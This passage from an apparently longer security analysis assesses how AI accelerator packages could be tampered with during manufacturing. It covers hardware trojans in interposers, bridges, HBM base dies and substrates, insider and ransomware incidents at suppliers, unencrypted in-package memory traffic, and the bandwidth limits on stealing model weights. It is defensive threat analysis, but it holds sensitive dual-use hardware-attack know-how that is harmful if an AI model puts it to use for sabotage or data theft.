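The designer's view matters most, since the designer knows what the processor, interposer and substrate should look like and can open as many finished packages as it is willing to destroy. HBM is a partial exception, because the memory maker designs most of the stack. But the designer learns about individual units mainly from files supplied by the companies that assembled and tested them, so an OSAT that tampered with a package might also write the report that the package had passed.

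The fourth claim would therefore be better if it left out the fab and focused on whether the designer or the buyer could find the change using checks that the suspected company does not control.

### Four kinds of tampering

A hardware trojan is a hidden change that leaks data, alters behaviour or causes failure. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, by Xi, Khan and colleagues, distinguishes transistor-level trojans, which add or remove logic inside a die, from package-level trojans, which are extra components added to the package. Trojans can be small. The paper cites a 2008 experiment in which researchers gained complete high-level access by adding 1,341 logic gates to a design. Those gates were inside the chip's own circuits. A component elsewhere in the package would have much more limited access, because it could only get the same information through the wires between the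 parts.

*ToSHI*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, sorts threats by whether they are in the chiplet (a die that a designer combines with others), the interposer or the finished package. They write that a trojan in a chiplet could cause denial of service, intercept confidential data such as encryption keys, or bias a neural network. In their model, the package designer buys other companies' chiplets through distributors without seeing the designs. That model only partly fits AI accelerators. Nvidia orders its processor dies directly from TSMC and has the design files, so the main outside silicon in its packages is the memory.

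Both papers and the interposer article come from the same institute at the University of Florida and share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. They are also based mostly on reasoning about what could go wrong in the production sequence, which is useful for listing the possibilities but does not establish how likely any of them is.

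Sabotage aims only to make the chip fail. Xi and colleagues describe attacks on the packaging materials, such as changing the resin under the dies so that it fills the gap unevenly and makes the package less reliable. Comparable defects in an interposer include voids in the vertical connections and cracks where they meet the flat wiring. A saboteur does not need to read any data, so the third claim is easier to satisfy.

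Xi and colleagues consider changing a recipe relatively easy because it takes little advanced knowledge. That is right if any kind of failure is enough. But a defect meant to ruin chips in a data centre has to be mild enough to pass burn-in and final test, yet severe enough to cause failure within the few years that a server is in use. Normal variation between units makes such a defect hard to produce reliably. It is not impossible, since accidental defects do sometimes get through testing.

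Most counterfeiters are after money, so they want the product to work well enough to sell. Xi and colleagues repeat a standard list of seven types of counterfeit: recycled, remarked, overproduced, defective or out of specification, cloned, sold with forged documents, and tampered with. At a packaging plant, the most likely types are extra units that the designer did not order and rejected parts sold as good. Nobody could realistically clone a leading processor die, but someone could swap in an inferior memory stack. A spy could use the same swap to introduce a trojan.

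If a company writes a secret key into each chip, anyone who copies the key during that step can later impersonate the chip. The theft does not change the hardware, so X-rays, electrical tests and even a complete teardown would not reveal it.

### Every unit, one batch or chosen units

Tampering also differs in how many chips it affects. A change to a mask, the design file behind it, a substrate pattern or a test program affects every part made or tested with it. After the first change, each extra unit needs no further work from the tamperer, but every unit carries the evidence, including any that a customer takes apart years later.

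A tamperer can change a batch through something the factory uses for a limited time, such as a drum of resin, a roll of insulating film or one machine's settings during a shift. This suits sabotage better than spying, because the tamperer has little control over who receives the batch.

Tampering with only selected units leaves the least evidence. Fuses and keys are natural targets because the tester writes them one chip at a time. Physical parts are harder to change selectively because someone has to take a particular package off the line or swap its components. The tamperer also has to know where the unit is going. A packager knows the product and perhaps the serial number, but a server maker or cloud company often decides later which data centre will receive the unit.

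If an inspector opens 20 packages at random and recognises every change, the chance of catching tampering depends on how many units carry it. If every unit does, as with an altered mask, the first package reveals it. If 1% of units do, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one unit in 10,000 does, the chance is about 0.2%. Real inspectors would miss some changes, so these figures are upper limits. Random teardowns are therefore a very poor defence against a tamperer who picks a few units, though they are a reasonable one against altered masks.

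### Who could do it

*Physical Security Roadmap for Heterogeneous Integration Technology* divides attackers into untrusted foundries and rogue employees of trusted ones. Xi and colleagues also count OSATs as possible adversaries. A company acting under government pressure and an outsider who breaks into the factory's network are two further cases that need separate treatment.

| Actor | Access | Knowledge it may lack | Main obstacle |
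|---|---|---|---|
| Complicit company | Its whole line, its records and its test results | How the dies use the signals that pass through its parts | Many staff would have to stay silent, and exposure could ruin the business |
| Coerced company | The same | The same, unless the government supplies it | Unwilling managers and staff may leak or do the minimum |
| Insider | One step, or one set of files | What inspectors check at other steps | Colleagues, logs and limited time |
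| Network intruder | Design files, machine settings and test software | Proprietary formats and how the process behaves | Cannot add a physical part from outside |

If TSMC itself were complicit, it would have little reason to tamper with the package. It receives the processor's mask data and makes the die, so it could put a trojan among the transistors, where it could reach far more of the chip and would be much harder to find. The packaging stage matters mainly as a route for those who cannot alter the die: an OSAT, a substrate maker, a memory maker, or an employee or intruder at one of TSMC's packaging plants.

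Limited knowledge of the chip constrains these actors. An OSAT handles the bumps under a die and has drawings of where each signal arrives, but it does not receive the logic design. It could cut or weaken a connection without knowing much more. To extract useful data from thousands of fast parallel wires, it would need to understand how the chip formats, scrambles or encrypts that data. A government could supply that knowledge using designs stolen elsewhere.

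How much damage an insider can do depends more on their job than their rank. A machine operator can damage a batch, but an engineer who releases mask data or test programs can affect every unit without handling any of them, because normal production applies the change to each one. Factories can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve each release, so that an insider would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

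An intruder is in a similar position to that engineer but understands the plant less well. Such an attack would probably look like ordinary espionage at first, because the intruder has to collect files and learn the process before changing anything useful. A theft of design data can therefore be an end in itself or preparation for tampering, and the victim may not be able to tell which.

### Intrusions and insider cases

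On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's computer systems and chip-making tools in Taiwan. Staff had made a mistake while installing software for a new tool, and the virus spread once they connected the tool to the network. Two days later, TSMC (2018) said that about 80% of the affected tools were working again and estimated the cost at about 3% of third-quarter revenue. It also said that the virus had not compromised data integrity or confidential information.

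TSMC treated this as an accident, and nothing suggests that the virus altered any chips. The incident matters here because the virus got in through a new machine, and packaging and test plants also install new machines from outside suppliers. They are now doing so very quickly.

Intruders have since broken into several of those suppliers. Advantest makes the testers that chip companies use for wafer test, final test and system-level test. It detected unusual activity on its network on 15 February 2026. Four days later, Advantest (2026) announced that an outsider appeared to have deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In March, Advantest's *IT System Incident Update* (2026) said that the attack had affected a limited portion of its systems, that production and shipments were continuing, and that its outside experts saw no sign of intruders still in the network.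 *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in October the company began telling people that the hackers had stolen personal information.

An altered tester program could affect many customers at once, so Advantest is among the most sensitive targets in this supply chain. In its two statements, Advantest discussed operations and stolen data but did not say whether investigators checked the software it supplies for its testers. There is no evidence that anyone changed that software, and a gang seeking a ransom would have little reason to.

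A similar attack hit Accretech America, the American subsidiary of Tokyo Seimitsu, a Japanese maker of wafer probers and dicing saws, on 4 May 2026. Tokyo Seimitsu's *Notification of Group Company's Cyber Incident in U.S* (2026) said the attack had not affected the rest of the group. Accretech America's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) later warned employees that the intruders might have obtained personal details such as social security and bank account numbers. The known harm was to staff and their families rather than to customers' chips.

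Both leading suppliers of substrates for AI servers have had incidents too, but on the available evidence, neither incident came close to a production line. Ransomware hit Unimicron on 30 January 2025. Security Affairs, quoting the company's announcement to the Taiwan Stock Exchange, identifies the victim as Unimicron's subsidiary in Shenzhen. Kovacs reports in *Circuit Board Maker Unimicron Targeted in Ransomware Attack* that a gang called Sarcoma published screenshots of documents and claimed to hold 377 GB of files. Unimicron expected little effect on its operations. Nobody has shown that the files included substrate designs for accelerators. If they did, the thieves would have some of the knowledge needed for tampering.

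Ibiden's corporate website showed unrelated pages on the morning of 13 April 2026. IBIDEN (2026) traced the problem to unauthorised access to an external web server and reported no effect on internal systems, manufacturing or shipping. A defaced website is almost no evidence of how secure Ibiden's factories are. ASE, SPIL and Amkor do not appear to have disclosed a comparable incident in 2026.

State-backed espionage is more relevant than ransomware, because spies have the patience that tampering would require. In July 2025, the security company Proofpoint reported in *Phish and Chips* that three Chinese state-sponsored groups had targeted Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. One of them targeted packaging and testing companies, as well as chip makers and their suppliers. According to the report, its members posed as a graduate student looking for work and emailed recruitment staff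 from hacked university accounts. One subject line mentioned the job of "bumping engineer", someone who works on a chip's solder bumps. The attachments led to software that would give the group remote control of the recipient's computer.

Proofpoint judged that the motive was most likely espionage and linked the campaigns to China's wish to make its own chips. It describes the emails and the malware but does not report that the group reached a packager's production systems. In a well-run company, a recruiter's computer is also well separated from mask files and testers. Still, the group chose packaging and test firms as targets and knew enough about the work to write a convincing job application.

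The best-documented insider case is about theft. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced a former employee of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, to ten years in prison for obtaining TSMC's trade secrets. He had once worked at TSMC and used his relationships with former colleagues to get them, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Four other people received sentences of up to six years, and the court fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million, about $4.8 million. The judge said the man mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work by helping his employer win business from TSMC. Tokyo Electron stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found that the company was involved as an organisation.

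Nobody in that case altered a product, but the case shows that people can use personal ties to get around the controls of a company with strong reasons to protect its secrets, and that the motive can be quite ordinary. It also shows that TSMC and the Taiwanese authorities catch some insiders and punish them heavily.

### The absence of a confirmed case

No company, government or laboratory has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan inserted during chip packaging. The closest well-known allegation concerns circuit boards. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported in "The Big Hack" that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Xi and colleagues use the story's title as a label for what an untrusted packaging plant could do, but that is not evidence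 that this has happened.

The known incidents are a skewed sample. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to get paid, and trade secret theft may come to light when a competitor uses the material. A successful trojan would stay hidden. A company or intelligence service that found one might also keep quiet, to protect its reputation or to watch the attacker.

The absence of publicly known cases is stronger evidence against tampering if a real case would probably have become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that accelerators have been tampered with at the packaging stage. If such a case had a 90% chance of becoming public, the absence of known cases should lower their estimate to about 0.5%. If that chance were only 10%, their estimate should fall only to about 4.5%.

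The second figure is probably closer for subtle changes. Xi and colleagues describe full reverse engineering of a chip as very expensive, slow and dependent on experts, so few people could find a trojan by accident. Crude sabotage would be easier to detect, because a data centre with thousands of accelerators would notice if one batch failed early, and the manufacturer would cut open the failed units to find out why.

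Cases might also be rare because someone who wants an AI model or a chip design can try to steal the file over a network, as the groups that Proofpoint followed seem to have been doing. Tampering during packaging costs more and takes longer, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. It makes most sense for someone who cannot get in through software, or who wants access that survives every software update.

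## Whether an interposer could hide a malicious circuit

An AI accelerator's processor can reach its memory only through the interposer, so the interposer carries nearly everything a spy would want. But most interposers contain only wiring, which cannot by itself pick out, store or send a secret. The danger depends on whether someone could add transistors beside the right wires, and on what those transistors could do without disturbing some of the fastest signals in the package.

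### What crosses the interposer

To run an AI model, a GPU first loads the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, into HBM, then reads them back across the interposer repeatedly as it works. Users' prompts and intermediate results take the same route. During training, so do the training data and updated weights. Aubrey writes in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* that each Rubin GPU can move up to 22 TB per second between its processor and its HBM. At that rate, it could read all 288 GB of its HBM in about 13 milliseconds.

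Other traffic crosses the interposer too. The two processor dies exchange data, and SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin has separate chiplets for its outside connections, one for the link to the CPU and a larger one for NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs. Nvidia encrypts both links once they leave the package, but its public descriptions don't specify whether the encryption happens before or after the data reaches these chiplets. If it happens after, this data also crosses the interposer unencrypted.

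### Where Nvidia's encryption stops

Nvidia offers a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to stop a data centre's operator from reading or changing a customer's code and data. On the CPU, the customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the rest of the server. In a step called attestation, the customer's software checks that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. The software also agrees a temporary encryption key with the GPU, and the two use it to encrypt whatever they send each other.

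Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the attacks that the first version of the H100's confidential computing was designed to resist, including software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe and DDR buses. PCIe is the standard connection between a CPU and a GPU, and DDR is the CPU's ordinary memory. Nertney uses "interposer" to mean a recording device plugged in between a connector and the part that normally fits into it, which differs from the term's meaning in chip packaging.

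Nertney excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks", but does not define the second phrase. He adds that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM, which Nvidia regards as safe from the usual tools for physical attacks, including interposers in his sense of the word.

The H100 protects this memory with access control instead of encryption. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU can set aside a large part of its memory, around 90% in the paper's example, and block direct access from outside. According to the paper, the design omits memory encryption because, under its threat model, opening the package and probing the wires is highly impractical. A firewall on the die can refuse a request for data, but it can't stop someone from reading signals on the wires between the die and the memory.

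Speed is probably another reason Nvidia leaves HBM unencrypted. Nertney lists HBM bandwidth among the things that confidential mode does not slow down, but the link to the CPU drops to about 4 GB per second because the CPU cannot encrypt any faster. Dedicated hardware can encrypt much faster, and Rubin encrypts NVLink traffic at up to 3.6 TB per second for each GPU. Encrypting HBM would mean handling about six times as much traffic, and it would add a small delay to every memory access. That looks possible, but it would take up chip area and power that Nvidia could otherwise use for computing.

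*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from the same group, explains in more detail that dense wiring and protective layers make the inside of the package difficult to attack, and that an attacker would probably destroy the chip. This is a good argument about a thief who has a finished GPU, but it does not apply to a company that makes the interposer or attaches the dies, because that company handles the wiring before the resin and the lid go on.

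Nvidia's later documents do not report a change in HBM encryption. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, August 2025) keeps the same goals and exclusions and adds encryption of NVLink on Blackwell. It drops the sentence about unencrypted HBM without replacing it, which is only weak evidence for or against HBM now being encrypted.

According to Nvidia's release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025), the GPU on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts its traffic with the card's memory chips, which sit outside the GPU package. The notes contain no such statement for the B200, which uses HBM inside the package. Nvidia therefore had working memory encryption in the Blackwell generation but, as far as its documents show, used it only where the wires leave the package.

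For Rubin, Aubrey lists encryption for PCIe, NVLink and NVLink-C2C (the link between CPU and GPU), but not for HBM. This suggests that HBM traffic on Rubin is still unencrypted, although Nvidia has not said so directly. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* page says that Rubin protects memory, but that could refer to access control. VentureBeat reported that Rubin encrypts every bus, but Nvidia's own list is the better guide.

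| Connection | Position | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Outside the package | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Outside the package | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| External memory, RTX PRO 6000 | Outside the package | Not applicable | Encrypted | Not applicable |
| Processor to HBM | Inside the package | Unencrypted | No encryption stated | No encryption stated |
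| Processor die to processor die | Inside the package | Not applicable | No encryption stated | No encryption stated |

Nvidia's design thus makes the package a trust boundary, treating the wires outside it as hostile and the wires inside it as safe. The wires inside are safe only if everyone who built the package was honest and careful.

Attestation does not rule out a tampered interposer. It checks the identity key in the processor die, the firmware and the security settings, and none of these would change if someone altered the wiring beneath the die. Nertney writes that hardware vendors' methods let customers be confident that nobody could meaningfully modify the hardware during shipping without detection. That claim is too strong for the interposer, because a genuine die on an altered interposer could still pass attestation.

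### What each kind of interposer could host

A passive interposer has no transistors. Someone who controlled its design or manufacture could cut a wire, join two wires together, make one too thin or route one to the wrong place. These changes can break the chip or make it unreliable, but they cannot be triggered by a key or a particular date, because that requires a circuit that can respond to what it receives.

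A rerouted wire could in principle carry an internal signal to an outside contact of the package, where a second device could record it. This would be awkward in practice because the memory's output circuits can drive a signal a few millimetres across an interposer but are not meant to drive it out to a circuit board. An attacker would also need someone to place the device on the board, and the extra wire would disturb the signal reaching the processor.

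A CoWoS-S interposer is called passive because it is designed without transistors, but it is made of silicon, and a fab with the right equipment could build transistors in it. The fab would have to do this before adding the copper wiring, because the heat needed to make transistors would damage the metal. An OSAT that receives finished interposer wafers therefore cannot add transistors to them. It would have to replace the interposer or insert a separate die. CoWoS-R uses a polymer interposer, so a separate die is the only option there.

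CoWoS-L is more exposed because its silicon bridges are already separate dies, and a bridge with transistors could look the same from above as one without. An attacker would still need to manufacture the false bridge with exactly the right wiring, at a line width below 1 µm, and get it into the supply of tested bridges. TSMC now controls most of this process for its own packages. If chip designers move to bridge-based packages from ASE and SPIL, more companies will handle the bridges.

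An active bridge or active interposer has transistors, a power supply and perhaps a clock by design, so an attacker would not have to add them, which is the hardest part of the job. The attacker could hide a malicious circuit among legitimate ones, where an inspector would expect to find transistors. Processor dies already have the same problem, but an active bridge would normally be much simpler and therefore easier to check against its design.

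A voltage regulator built into the interposer would have transistors and plenty of power but no connection to the data wires. It could lower the voltage to part of the processor, causing errors or a shutdown. It could also measure how much current the processor draws, which reveals something about the work in progress but far less than a copy of the model would.

| Part | Transistors | Nearby traffic | Most a change could do |
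|---|---|---|---|
| Passive silicon interposer | None by design | All traffic between dies | Break or weaken connections |
| Polymer interposer | None | All traffic between dies | Break or weaken connections |
| Passive bridge | None by design | Traffic between two neighbours | Break connections; more if someone swaps in an active bridge |
| Active bridge or interposer | Yes | Whatever the design routes through it | Read or alter data under chosen conditions |
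| Voltage regulator | Yes | Power only | Cause faults; observe the processor's workload |
| HBM base die | Yes | All data for one memory stack | Read or alter data under chosen conditions |

The base die of an HBM stack, which is separate from the interposer, is a better place to hide a malicious circuit than any passive interposer or bridge. It already receives every request to its stack, and it has power, a clock and ordinary logic circuits. A trojan there would not need to attach anything to the fast wires. Someone who could corrupt a memory maker would have little reason to attempt the harder job of hiding a trojan in one of those passive parts.

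### Power, access and a trigger

A circuit that steals data needs power, a connection to useful signals, a trigger to activate it and a way to send the data out.

Power is the easiest to get, since supply wires run throughout the interposer, but the circuit needs more of it the more data it reads. If receiving one bit takes one picojoule, a plausible figure for a fast on-package link, reading all 22 TB (176 trillion bits) per second would take 176 W. Even in a package that uses 2,000 W, engineers would notice an extra 9%. Eight HBM4 stacks have about 16,000 data wires. Reading only 64 of them would take about 0.7 W, too little to stand out from the normal variation between units, but the circuit would see only about 0.4% of the traffic.

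Connecting to the wires is harder. At 22 TB per second, each data wire carries about 10.7 billion bits per second, so each bit lasts less than a tenth of a nanosecond. A transistor attached to the wire adds electrical load, which blurs the change from one bit to the next. Rubin has little margin for this blurring. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia asked for pin speeds well above the HBM4 standard and that memory makers had trouble reaching them. SemiAnalysis expected the first units to run at closer to 20 TB per second.

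Thin margins help the defender because a tapped wire is more likely to fail when the manufacturer tests the memory at full speed. They also help the attacker a little, because when many untampered units struggle to reach the target speed, engineers may treat a slow wire as one more weak part and not suspect tampering. But an altered mask would put the slow wires in the same place on every unit, so a manufacturer that compared its test results might notice the pattern.

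Even a perfect tap would capture only fragments of the data. A memory controller usually spreads neighbouring data across several stacks and channels to read it in parallel. A circuit beside one of eight stacks would see about an eighth of the data, and only someone who knew how that controller assigns addresses could put it in order. Error-correction bits and any scrambling would make the data harder to reconstruct.

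A trigger lets a malicious circuit stay inactive during testing. It might respond only to a particular address or data pattern, which ordinary tests are unlikely to produce by chance. Only an active component can contain a trigger. The closest equivalent in a passive interposer is a weak spot that breaks after months of heating and cooling, but its maker could not choose the day it breaks.

An interposer has ample room for a malicious circuit. The 2008 experiment mentioned earlier used 1,341 logic gates. At about 1.5 µm² each, which is typical of a 65 nm process, they would cover 0.002 mm², less than a millionth of a large silicon interposer. The main difficulty is manufacturing, because building even one transistor means putting the entire wafer through many extra steps, with extra masks. These steps would take machine time and leave entries in the factory's logs, so an employee working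 alone could hardly add them unnoticed. They might also create new defects on a production line that now has very few.

A complicit company with its own fab can manage these obstacles because it controls the logs. But TSMC, the company best placed to do this, already has a better target in the processor die.

### Getting the data out

An interposer has no network connection of its own, so a malicious circuit inside one would need another way to send out stolen data. It might slightly vary the chip's power use or emit a faint radio signal, but someone would need a receiver close by, in a rack full of other equipment that also varies its power use and emits radio noise. To use the GPU's normal connections instead, the circuit would have to change data that software later sends out, which requires close knowledge of the software or an accomplice who controls it. Encryption on the outside links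 would then allow only the intended recipient of that traffic to read the stolen data.

The speed at which a malicious circuit can send data out limits what a spy can steal. The table shows how long it would take to send either a 256-bit encryption key or all 2.3 trillion bits in Rubin's 288 GB of HBM. The three speeds are examples, not measurements of real trojans.

| Speed of the exit | 256-bit key | 288 GB of HBM |
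|---|---|---|
| 1 kbit/s | About a quarter of a second | 73 years |
| 1 Mbit/s | About a quarter of a millisecond | 27 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | Less than a microsecond | 38 minutes |

Stealing a model this way is infeasible at the lowest speed, but becomes possible at 1 Mbit/s if the same weights stay in memory for a month. The spy would also need a circuit to collect the data in an orderly way, because the memory supplies it about 176 million times faster than the output channel can send it.

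Large models complicate the calculation because they run on many GPUs at once. A model with one trillion weights at four bits each takes up 500 GB. Spread evenly over the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack, that is about 7 GB per GPU. A single altered GPU could leak only 1/72 of the model, which is of limited use. If all 72 were altered and each leaked its share at 1 Mbit/s, the whole model could get out in about 15 hours. At 1 kbit/s, it would take almost two years. An altered mask could put the circuit in every GPU, but the spy would need to receive 72 separate signals and reassemble them.

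Keys are much better suited to slow exfiltration, provided that they cross the interposer at all. According to Gu, Stephen and colleagues, the keys that protect data in transit may be stored in GPU memory. But these keys are temporary, and they help only a spy who has also recorded the encrypted traffic. The GPU's permanent identity key should stay out of reach. Gu, Valdez and colleagues find that it is stored in fuses on the die and that only one security processor there can read it.

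The most valuable small secret might be the key to an encrypted file of weights, because a thief who already had the file would need only those 256 bits to get the whole model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says customers can release such keys to the confidential virtual machine after attestation. That machine runs on the CPU, and if the customer's software decrypts the file there, the key need never enter the GPU's memory.

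Sabotage, unlike spying, doesn't require getting data out. A passive change could make a chip fail, although a crude one would show up at test. HBM interfaces have spare wires that can replace faulty ones, and error correction repairs small mistakes and usually records them, so a weak connection might only slow the chip or lead an operator to replace it. An active circuit could do subtler damage by changing numbers during a training run. To evade error correction, it would also have to change the check bits at full speed, which involves most of the same difficulties as spying.

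Premature failure is therefore the most plausible goal for an attack through an interposer. Stealing a key requires an active component and some luck in where the key travels. Stealing a large model also requires a fast way to get data out of many GPUs, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone has one.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Published research supports the general worry better than it supports any particular attack on an interposer. In *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs*, a 2025 conference paper, Halder and Ray consider a supply chain of chiplet designers, foundries and assemblers who may not trust one another. They write that a malicious interposer supplier could add trojan circuits or reroute signals, and that a dishonest assembly house could alter the vertical connections. The finished stack would hide these layers from an inspector. They also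 suggest triggers specific to stacked chips, such as a change in temperature or a pattern in the signals between layers.

Halder and Ray list possible threats but do not present a working trojan or a simulation of one. They do not distinguish passive interposers from active ones, so they do not explain where the trojan circuit would get its transistors. In their most detailed example, the malicious logic is in an accelerator chiplet that watches other chiplets exchange encryption keys. They also work at the University of Florida, so their paper adds little independent support to the three threat surveys discussed earlier.

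Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2022) simulated an attack in *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems*. Processor cores keep copies of data in small, fast memories called caches. Cache coherence is the system of messages that stops one core from using an old copy after another core has changed the data. The attack depends on the cores acting on these messages without checking whether the sender has permission to use that part of memory.

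The simulated processor had 64 cores in eight chiplets, joined by an interposer. A trojan in one chiplet, next to a core's cache controller, was set to attack a specific memory address. When the trojan detected that address in use, it claimed ownership of the data, kept the replies from reaching its own core and wrote a false value back to memory. In the test, a program on a different chiplet filled a list with zeros and ones, and when it read the list back, the first entry had changed from 1 to 5. Every message was legal under the protocol, so nothing alerted the software to the change.

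A trojan in one chiplet could alter data anywhere in the shared memory without having to sit between the victim and the memory. This matters for AI hardware because, according to Aubrey, the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU share a single coherent pool of memory.

But the malicious part was a chiplet, and the interposer only carried the messages. A passive interposer could not do the same, because it cannot send messages of its own. The simulated protocol also belongs to a family used in AMD's CPUs, and Nvidia's protocol may well work differently. The simulator, gem5, models how the parts of a computer behave, but does not test whether the extra circuit would fit in a real chip, meet timing requirements or escape inspection. Chacon and colleagues even propose an interposer from a trusted factory as a place to put defences.

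No published study appears to report a working trojan built in an interposer or a silicon bridge, but researchers have built them in processors. The 2008 experiment ran on a reprogrammable chip. In 2016 a team at the University of Michigan had a processor manufactured with a tiny hidden circuit that could give an attacker control after a rare sequence of events. Both trojans were in the processor's own logic, where power and signals were readily available.

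Attacks on ordinary memory are much further along. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, a device that sits between a server's DDR5 memory module and its socket and records the traffic. They built it for less than $1,000, partly from second-hand equipment, and used it to recover secret keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems. The memory was encrypted, but they exploited the fact that encrypting the same data at the same address always gave the same result.

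The researchers had advantages that an interposer trojan would lack. The contacts on a DDR5 module are 0.85 mm apart, compared with 30 to 60 µm for microbumps, and anyone with access to the server can unplug the module. The researchers could also slow the memory down and keep the recording equipment outside the machine, with as much power and storage as they liked. A trojan would have to work at full speed in a sealed package, and its makers would have to finish the design months before the chip reached a customer.

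A spy who can get into the data centre would therefore do better to tap the server's memory than to tamper with the supply of interposers. An interposer trojan is attractive only to someone who can influence a factory but cannot get near the finished machines, and that person has the most trouble receiving the data it collects.

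## Whether a substrate or its insulating film could be used for tampering

Every signal that enters or leaves an AI accelerator crosses its substrate, and so does all its power. Memory traffic usually does not, because in a CoWoS package it stays on the interposer above, so a substrate maker has less data to steal than an interposer maker. But some accelerators will send their memory traffic through the substrate, and manufacturers are starting to bury silicon parts in substrates, which used to be plain wiring boards.

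### What the substrate carries

Many of a substrate's contacts deliver power. AI chips run at low voltages, so they need very large currents. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era*, an Intel white paper (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), puts the current in modern accelerator packages at several thousand amperes. The other contacts carry data and control signals.

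| Connection | Content | Encryption on Nvidia's GPUs | Use to a tamperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Current for every die | Not applicable | Observe the workload; cause faults |
| Link to the CPU | Model weights during loading, prompts, results | In confidential mode | Copy data when the mode is off |
| NVLink, to other GPUs | Intermediate results, parts of the model | In confidential mode, from Blackwell on | Copy data when the mode is off |
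| Clock and reset | Timing pulses | None needed | Stop or disturb the chip |
| Management | Temperature and power readings, commands from the server | Usually none | Read or falsify the chip's condition |
| Debug | Access to the chip's internal state | Usually none; fuses can block access | Considerable if access is open |

Customers get this encryption only if they turn on confidential computing. Even then, the CPU and GPU send their first messages unencrypted because they have not yet agreed on a key. Nvidia designed the encryption to protect against people who tap the circuit board, but it protects the substrate equally well because the same wires run through both.

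With confidential mode off, a tap hidden in the substrate could read a model's weights as the GPU loads them over its link to the CPU. On an H100, this link has only 16 lanes in each direction, compared with thousands of memory wires, so the tap would need few connections. But each lane carries 32 billion bits per second, so a bit lasts about 31 trillionths of a second. That is a third as long as on one of Rubin's memory wires, so the tap would have to disturb the signal even less than one on those wires. It would also need a way to send the data out, and anyone who can get into the data centre can reach the same signals on the circuit board.

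### Accelerators with memory links in the substrate

*Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* describes how, in Intel's EMIB packages, the substrate factory embeds the silicon bridges in the board, encloses them and builds the last connections on top. Data moving between the processor and its HBM therefore passes through a part that the substrate factory installed.

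Google is the most important customer for this design. Its AI accelerator, the TPU, will reportedly use EMIB (Liu, 2026, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*), and its order with Intel is reportedly for 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). In December 2026, Intel said it had started making the first batches of a package about 120 mm square using EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB. It also said it had validated HBM from all three big memory makers (GeekRadar, 2026, *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers*). TSMC is reportedly working on a similar method (Chen, 2026, *TSMC reportedly develops EMIB-like packaging to counter Intel*).

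If such a package leaves its memory traffic unencrypted, as the H100 does, the factory that embeds the bridges can reach the same data as an interposer maker can. But it could not make a false bridge by itself, because substrate factories can form copper lines about 9 µm wide, far too coarse for a bridge. The bridge that Intel showed for EMIB-T also has ten metal layers, vertical connections for power and built-in capacitors, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A tamperer would need a silicon fab to copy these features and add a hidden circuit, and the substrate factory would then swap the parts.

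### Capacitors and regulators inside the substrate

An AI chip's demand for current can change faster than a regulator on the circuit board can respond. Decoupling capacitors close to the dies store a little charge and supply it until the regulator responds. Manufacturers used to solder them to the top and bottom of the package, but dies now fill nearly all of the top and solder balls crowd the bottom, so the remaining space is inside the substrate.

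Intel is developing one type of capacitor for the layers of insulating film and another for the core. The substrate maker LG Innotek has shown samples with silicon capacitors inside, according to Passive Components Blog's *LG Innotek Demonstrates FC-BGA Substrates With Embedded Silicon Capacitors* (2026). The start-up Saras Micro Devices sells embedded capacitors as a ready-made module, according to Electronic Design's *Startup Puts Passives in the Package for AI Power Delivery* (2025).

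Voltage regulators are also moving closer to the processor, because carrying a large current at low voltage wastes power. In an example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, a 1 kW GPU turns 66% of the power supplied to the board's regulator into useful work (826 W of 1,252 W). For a 5 kW GPU, this falls to 42% (3,472 W of 8,301 W). Intel's solution is a regulator chip that takes in power at up to 2.4 V and converts it next to the processor. The chip can be less than 100 µm thick, thin enough to fit between the substrate's wiring layers directly under the die.

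Silicon capacitors in a substrate would make tampering harder to notice. A piece of silicon would be suspicious in a substrate that should contain only copper, resin and glass. But if the design includes dozens of silicon capacitors, an inspector has to know where each one belongs and what should be inside it. Replacing a capacitor with a malicious part would not change the number of parts on an X-ray image. The replacement could also use the capacitor's power and ground connections, whereas an added part would need new ones.

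A capacitor has no data connection, so to read the link to the CPU, a tamperer would also have to change the substrate's wiring, which the designer can compare with its own drawings. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to check each part before embedding it, because one bad component means scrapping the whole package, as Counterpoint Research points out.

### What a buried part could observe

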